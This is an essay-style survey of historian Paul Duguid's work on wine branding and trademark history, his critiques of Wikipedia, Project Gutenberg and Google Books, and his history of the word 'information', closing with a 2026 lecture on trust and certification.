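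In *Developing the Brand* (2003), Duguid tested this view on the alcohol trade from 1800 to 1880, using trade papers, court reports, newspaper advertisements, the records of port firms and accounts of what consumers did. He concluded that chains of small firms played an earlier and significant part in creating modern brands. These firms used brands against direct competitors, but also to discipline the other firms in their chain, which they did not control. In the port trade, the small firm's brand came first and helped it become a larger, integrated firm.

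Alcohol was a favourable case for this argument because its quality was hard to judge and it passed through many hands. Chandler's sequence could still be right for goods that left a factory in sealed packets, but it cannot explain the origin of brands in general if wine merchants were using them decades earlier.

In *French Connections*, Duguid (2009) argued that France largely led Britain and the United States in developing trademark law, though historians had tended to assume that those two countries led and continental Europe followed. France passed a law against counterfeiting artisans' marks in 1803, about 70 years before either country had a comparable national law. Its law of 1857 protected foreigners' marks if their governments protected French ones, and France then negotiated treaties on these terms with Britain in 1860 and the United States in 1869. The United States passed its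 first federal trademark law in 1870, and Britain opened its register in 1876. In a summary of his argument, Duguid wrote that both countries' laws were "almost directly in response" to the French treaties.

The dates support his argument, at least for the national laws. French pressure explains less about the underlying right, because English judges had been growing more willing to protect marks since about the 1820s and New York passed its own trademark law in 1845.

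### Counting trademarks

Duguid, da Silva Lopes and Mercer counted trademark registrations in France, Britain and the United States over about a century to compare how much businesses used these laws (*Shifting Patterns in Marks and Registration*, 2007). They used official bulletins and patent office reports, and counted individual marks where no digest existed. They published the study as *Reading registrations* (2010) in *Trademarks, Brands and Competitiveness*, which da Silva Lopes and Duguid edited. The book's contributors came from marketing, law and economics as well as history.

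The consumer goods in the table are those that people use up, such as food, drink, tobacco, medicines and toiletries.

| Country | Marks registered up to 1960 | Consumer goods, share in 1900 | Consumer goods, share in 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1,142,367 | 67% | 46% |
| United States | 639,849 | 50% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 436,744 | 56% | 34% |

France registered more marks than Britain and the United States put together. It also led in registrations per person in every year except 1877–78 and 1883–84, when changes in the law brought a rush of British applications. The United States came last in almost every year. There was no such gap in patents, so the French lead seems peculiar to trademarks. Duguid and colleagues concluded that the United States had followed other countries in trademarks, and that historians might need to reconsider its place in the second industrial revolution.

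The count is better evidence of historians' neglect of France than of who was best at branding. French firms tended to register several marks each, and many marks belonged to small businesses that soon vanished from the historical record. Da Silva Lopes and Duguid saw this as part of the registers' value, because the registers preserve famous marks as well as forgotten ones that shaped the markets of their day.

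American firms also had less reason to register for part of the period. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law in 1879, and Congress did not fully restore protection for domestic businesses until 1905. In *Call This Progress?*, Duguid, Housewright and McDiarmid pointed out that American trademark law was unstable at the time when, on the usual account, stable institutions were helping big corporations grow. But the gap in the law cannot explain the whole French lead, because France stayed ahead until 1940.

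American law was slower still to protect marks that belong to a group. An association's members share a collective mark, while a certification mark shows that goods meet a standard or come from a particular place. Congress added both to federal law in the Lanham Act of 1946, which people have generally praised as forward-looking. In *A Case of Prejudice?*, Duguid (2012) argued that states had used such marks widely since the nineteenth century and that international conventions had long pressed for them. He found Congress's decision to leave them out in 1905 stranger than its decision to include them in 1946.

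### The crown's brand and the merchant's name

The Companhia's stamp, an early mark of this kind, is central to Câmara, da Silva Lopes and Fredona's study of port and Madeira. They agree with Duguid that brands of some sort existed long before large manufacturers. They also cite his judgement that the Companhia did much to restore port's reputation in Britain, despite its "draconian and capricious" rules.

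Duguid was mainly interested in private firms that used their names to gain power over their trading partners. Câmara and colleagues instead emphasize marks backed by a state or a chartered company, which helped every merchant allowed to sell the product. They call these marks "proto-brands", because a modern brand also sets one firm's goods apart and has legal protection.

Madeira, a fortified wine from the Portuguese island of that name, is a useful comparison with port because it had no Companhia. When Portugal ordered in 1800 that barrels from the island carry a mark of origin, the British consul, Charles Murray, led British and Portuguese merchants in a campaign against the law, and the government revoked it in 1801. Câmara and colleagues argue that the British East India Company's reputation served the same purpose. The company bought Madeira for its forts in India, and a contract of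 1789 required wine of the "best quality" in casks bearing the company's mark. Newspapers in Calcutta advertised "the Company's Madeira", though the phrase may only have meant that the company owned the wine.

Some of the Madeira evidence supports Duguid, because it shows small private brands in a wine trade, of just the kind he described. The merchant Guiomar de Sá Vilhena marked her casks for India with DG, for Dona Guiomar. In 1800 Domingos de Oliveira told the authorities that he put D.O. on his Madeira and OLIVEIRA on his wine from the Azores, so that nobody would confuse them.

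Madeira wine fits less well with Duguid's explanation of why port merchants specialized. It too was fortified and of uncertain quality, yet the Gordons, one of the island's leading merchant families, also dealt in grain, herring and flax. The island had to import much of its food, which gave its wine merchants a good reason to trade in other things. Even so, the comparison suggests that the difficulty of judging wine was not enough to make merchants specialize, and that port's regulations and its concentration on the British market also mattered.

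## The history and quality of information: work at Berkeley

In autumn 2006 Duguid was due to co-teach two courses at Berkeley, one on the quality of information and one on its history. SSP said the first explored his interest in the "authority, authenticity, and warranting of information", meaning who vouches for it and how. He had studied how port buyers handled that problem and was now examining it for websites.

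The history course covered the period from the cave paintings at Lascaux to WhatsApp in fifteen weeks. In a 2015 post on the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog, Duguid wrote that such a naive plan probably revealed that neither teacher was a historian. He was being modest, as he had been publishing research on the port trade since the 1990s.

### Good software and good texts

In *Limits of Self-organization* (2006), an article in the online journal *First Monday*, Duguid asked whether "peer production" was as reliable outside software as within it. Volunteers had built the Linux operating system and much other open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and change, and by then many people expected similar methods to produce good encyclopedias and digital libraries.

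Duguid thought its defenders depended on two "laws of quality". The programmer Eric Raymond had named the first Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If enough people test a program, someone will soon notice each fault and someone will see how to fix it. Duguid answered that this works for software because the people who test code usually know something about code, and because a program has to compile and run. Some bad work therefore fails whatever its author thinks of it, whereas a Wikipedia article has no such test to pass.

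Duguid named the other law after the essayist Paul Graham, who had written that "the good stuff spreads, and the bad gets ignored". Duguid doubted that constant editing always improves a text. He pointed out that the framers of the American constitution believed in open debate but deliberately made the constitution hard to amend.

Duguid looked at three services. Gracenote was a database of the contents of compact discs, and he held it to the modest standard that Act I of an opera should play before Act II. Project Gutenberg publishes out-of-copyright books online, and he read its edition of *Tristram Shandy*, Laurence Sterne's eighteenth-century novel full of typographic jokes. After the parson Yorick dies, Sterne prints a black page in mourning, which Gutenberg's plain text failed to reproduce. Later, where Sterne inserted marbled pages, the volunteer editor put "(two marble plates)", which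 a reader could easily take for one of Sterne's own asides.

The choice of edition did more harm. Duguid guessed that copyright had ruled out modern editions, and that the editor had not wanted to damage a valuable early one by scanning it. That left a nineteenth-century text, but the critic R. C. Bald had traced most errors in *Tristram Shandy* to popular editions of that century. Publishers and libraries had spent a hundred years making such editions harder to find, and Gutenberg had made one of the worst among the easiest to get.

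On Wikipedia, Duguid concentrated on the articles about Sterne and Daniel Defoe. In *The quality of peer production*, the technology writer Nicholas Carr reported that Duguid found plagiarism, unreliable sources and sloppy writing on the site, and showed that an article could get worse as edits accumulated. Duguid admitted that the two novelists were a backwater of Wikipedia, but he thought they were a fair test because ordinary readers can't tell when they have reached such a part of the site. People who use open-source programs often have some skill with computers, whereas people look up Defoe in an encyclopedia because they don't know much about him.

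Graham Hill, responding to Carr's post, objected that quality means fitness for a purpose. Hill argued that Wikipedia was good enough for a first overview and pointed readers to better sources, and that a prudent reader would check several sources anyway. Another reader, Jesse Ezell, objected that compilers catch little more than syntax errors, so people still decide what counts as a bug. Ezell was right about compilers, but users can tell that a program has stopped working even if they have no idea why, whereas a false sentence about Defoe gives readers no such sign. Hill's argument is stronger for readers who follow the references than for those who want a quick answer.

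Duguid did not want people to abandon these projects. In a passage quoted in *Peer production and the 'laws of quality'* (2006), he called Gutenberg and Wikipedia "tremendous achievements" but complained that they got the condescending praise people give to a bake sale. His few examples show that the two laws can fail, but not how often. The examples also describe what readers found in 2006. Project Gutenberg released another text of *The life and opinions of Tristram Shandy, gentleman* in March 2012, and Wikipedia's editors have had twenty years to revise the two articles.

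### Google's copies of the same novel

In December 2004, Google announced that it would scan the books of several research libraries, including Harvard's. With a rich company and great libraries behind it, the project might have been expected to do better than volunteers. Duguid (2007) tested the result in *Inheritance and loss?*, again using *Tristram Shandy*. Scanning should have reproduced the novel's black page without difficulty.

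He first distinguished two ways of assuring quality online. Some methods were new and depended on the internet, such as the review of open-source code by thousands of people. Others were inherited, as when the website of the *New York Times* relied on the reputation and habits of checking that the newspaper had developed in print. Google Books drew on the reputation of the libraries, and Duguid wanted to know whether it had also inherited their quality.

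Duguid searched for the novel on 17 June 2007. The first result was a scan of Harvard's copy of an 1896 edition. The scan had cut off the left edge of the opening page, so the novel's first words, "I wish", appeared as "WISH". Other pages were illegible at the edges. The edition also had no black page, and even a perfect scan of it would have disappointed him.

The second result was a Stanford copy from 1904, in which the first page of the story was blank. Its second chapter had nothing in common with the Harvard copy's, because it was volume II of a set, but Google's record gave no volume number. The only clue was a list of illustrations, which Google had mistaken for the table of contents. A reader at Stanford would have had to get through more than 80 catalogue entries and visit an auxiliary library to come across this volume.

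Google also linked to copies for sale. One, priced at $37.95, was a printout of the Gutenberg text that Duguid had criticized the year before.

The historian Dan Cohen thought the article "very clever" but asked for a more balanced discussion. He agreed that the project was flawed, and had pointed out fingers in some of the scans, but called Google Books "an easy target". One eccentric novel is a poor basis for judging millions of books, and Duguid conceded that readers might doubt the choice, size and significance of his sample. A clipped page may just be bad luck, but the missing volume numbers are more serious because Google seemed to ignore them generally, which would have affected any multivolume work.

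In 2007 Duguid had a further reason to worry about faults in Google's project. It was so large that he thought nobody would pay for a rival, and libraries were unlikely to lend their books for scanning twice. If so, readers would have to accept whatever Google had produced.

Duguid concluded that Google's technicians romanticized books more than librarians did. They saw books as storehouses of wisdom and wanted to get the contents out, so they regarded details like volume numbers as obstacles. But Sterne refers back and forth between his volumes, so readers need the divisions to follow him.

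### A smell of vinegar

The paper a letter is written on can also carry information. In a lecture published in 2026, *On the Social Life of Information*, Duguid recalled working in a Portuguese archive beside a researcher who kept sniffing nineteenth-century letters. During cholera outbreaks the Portuguese post had disinfected letters with vinegar, so the smell and stains helped historians trace how the disease spread. The words were no help, because the writers feared for their trade and insisted that all was well. A recipient at the time might also have smelled the vinegar and doubted the writer's assurances.

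Scanning the letters would make them easier to find, search and preserve, but would not capture the smell. A good colour image might show the stains, and an archivist could note the smell in the catalogue, but would think to do so only if they already knew it meant something.

### From Locke's mind to Godwin's books

Duguid used the history of the word "information" to trace the idea that one can take information out of a document and leave the rest behind. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan wrote of an age of information in 1964, but Duguid (2015) pointed out in *The Ageing of Information* that Vicesimus Knox, an English clergyman and essayist, had used the phrase in 1778.

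Earlier writers had mostly meant something else by "information". When John Locke said in 1690 that he had written his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* "for my own Information", he meant that the work would instruct him. Information in this sense was a process in his mind. In 1793 the political philosopher William Godwin described authors who collected "the scattered information" on their subject. For Godwin, information was something an author could take from other people's writings and put unchanged into a new book.

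The US Constitution dates from the middle of this change. It requires the president to "give the congress information" on the state of the union, which a modern reader takes as an order to hand something over. In Alexander Hamilton's draft, however, the president was to communicate "all such matters as may be necessary for their information", where information was the effect the matters would have on Congress. Decades later Judge Joseph Story praised the clause for making the president present "all facts and information", plainly using the word for the material delivered. Duguid found it hard to say where the final text stood between these two uses.

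Duguid thought that printing had encouraged the new sense of "information", since publishers constantly copied text from one work into another. Dictionaries advertised the information they contained. Knox himself profited from a copyright ruling of 1774 by compiling *Elegant Extracts*, an anthology of passages taken from other books.

Theories of the mind had a similar effect. David Hartley explained thought by vibrations in the body and the associations they produced in the mind. He used "information" for both what the senses give and what the mind receives, which left little room for judgement between the two. A critic, Joseph Berington, wondered how the senses could have information to pass on unless each was also a brain. Hartley accepted that his system was one of "absolute necessity", and relied on God to ensure that the information was right.

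The verb "inform" made it easy to think that information works by itself, and that supplying it would reform society. If A tells B something, B may not take it in, but "A informed B" suggests that B now knows it. Knox wrote in the 1790s that if the press gave the people "fair and full information", they would do what was right. John Sinclair filled 21 volumes with facts about Scotland in the belief that they would promote its prosperity. Locke had used the word "information" once in his *Two Treatises* on government, whereas Godwin used it 34 times in *Political Justice*, a comparison Duguid called a crude indicator.

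The enthusiasm did not last. Edmund Burke used "news-paper information" as a byword for nonsense or lies. Writers began to specify "useful information", which implied that much of it was useless. "Man of information" had been a compliment, but people increasingly added another quality, as in "information and integrity", as if information alone were no longer enough. Duguid saw a similar course in the twentieth century, when people at first wanted all the information they could get and later felt that they could not avoid having too much.

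Duguid did say that disenchantment with information grew alongside the enthusiasm for it, and his evidence fits that better than it fits a rise followed by a fall. Oliver Goldsmith gave the phrase "man of information" to a charlatan in a 1768 play, ten years before Knox announced an age of information. In 1772 Bishop Richard Watson was already arguing that people of different abilities would not reach the same beliefs from the same information. Burke was never likely to share the radicals' hopes, so his scorn doesn't show that anyone lost faith.

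The 2026 lecture has better evidence, an example of one person changing his mind. Thomas Jefferson once said he would rather have newspapers without a government than a government without newspapers. Later he complained that a man who never looked at a newspaper was better informed than one who read them.

### Why he studies how people used the word

Historians often take a modern idea of information and look for it in the past. Duguid admired some of this work, but he saw a difficulty for a course on the subject, because if information has always been everywhere, it has no history to teach. When asked when the age of information began, his students regularly answered, "with the Big Bang."

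Definitions of information did not help Duguid much. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of information, defined it as what reduces uncertainty. Duguid wrote that this works brilliantly in engineering, but that students can easily think of information that made them less certain, and that Shannon's definition is itself an example. He therefore asked what people in the past considered to be information, as the historian Peter Burke had done for knowledge. This allowed him to ask why the word became important at a particular time and what people then hoped it would do.

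The method has a drawback, which he partly acknowledged when he compared it to seeing by a tallow candle. A history of the word "information" would leave out a clerk who kept registers but never called them information, although the clerk belongs in a history of how people stored and used what they knew.

### The companion and its critic

Such clerks do appear in *Information: A Historical Companion* (2021), which Duguid edited with the historians Ann Blair, Anja-Silvia Goeing and Anthony Grafton. The book has 881 pages, with 13 long chapters and 101 shorter entries, according to Harvard Magazine. The chapters cover the medieval Islamic world and early modern East Asia as well as Europe, and the entries include bells, scribes, photocopiers and khipu, the knotted cords of the Andes. Duguid wrote the introduction and the twelfth chapter, "Communication, Computation, and Information".

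In 2024 the editors published the main chapters separately as *Information: A Short History*, with a new introduction and a glossary. The publisher's contributor notes now list Duguid as adjunct professor emeritus at Berkeley.

The literary historian Clifford Siskin found much of value in the companion but thought it lacked an account of change. In *The Advancement of Knowledge Now*, a review article in *History and Theory*, Siskin (2025) objected to its premise that "every age is an information age". In his view this belief pushed aside the questions "why information?" and "why now?", and left no place for the possibility that knowledge advances, by which he meant progress in explaining things. He sketched a second companion whose main task would be to identify and classify change, and ended by using the history of knowledge to rethink "hallucination" in generative AI.

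His first complaint doesn't fit Duguid's own research well, since the 2015 article is about how the meaning of "information" changed, and the accompanying blog post raised much the same questions as Siskin. The second is harder to answer, because a historian who reports what people called information can show that Hartley and Locke used the word differently, but needs some other standard to judge whether either of them explained the mind better.

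### Faster machines, and whom to believe

The 2026 lecture, *On the Social Life of Information*, appears in *Histories of the Fact in the West*, where the contents page lists it as "On the Social Life of Technology". Much of the lecture revisits the work at Xerox and the six Ds, but Duguid also made two remarks about present-day AI.

Duguid recalled that IBM had advertised in 1977 that information was the name of the age, and had offered to help customers who were drowning in it. People later said that "information technology" was driving the age, meaning first the computer, then the internet, then the web. He said that today one might add large language models and artificial intelligence, since people present all of these as fuelling a continual information revolution.

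The other remark followed his description of Moore's Law as the idea that information technologies become more and more efficient. He said that this way of thinking persists, particularly in conversations about AI. On this view, even if current tools seem "somewhat inept", faster machines will arrive and solve the problems that people cannot solve now. He called this promise "deeply problematic", though very influential, and said that he would return to the point. He went on to criticize the habit of treating every difficulty as a lack of information, but he didn't mention current AI again. He also didn't say which problems faster machines would fail to solve, so he was questioning a line of reasoning, not making a forecast.

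Most of his argument concerned trust. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone can tell a true physician from a false one, since a patient who needs a doctor's advice cannot judge it. Duguid answered that people look at who vouches for the advice. They rely on licences and degrees, much as wine drinkers rely on trademarks. In Gold Rush California, state assayers stamped ingots "CAL 1850" to certify the gold, and he saw Berkeley's "Cal" as a descendant of that stamp. He saw this reliance on certification as a reason to distrust endism.

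This moves Socrates' problem from the doctor to the licensing board, because a patient who cannot judge one may be unable to judge the other. In the discussion after the lecture, Duguid accepted that institutions can go wrong. But a board is responsible for thousands of doctors, and its mistakes leave a record that journalists, courts and other doctors can examine. A patient alone cannot check a single piece of advice as thoroughly.
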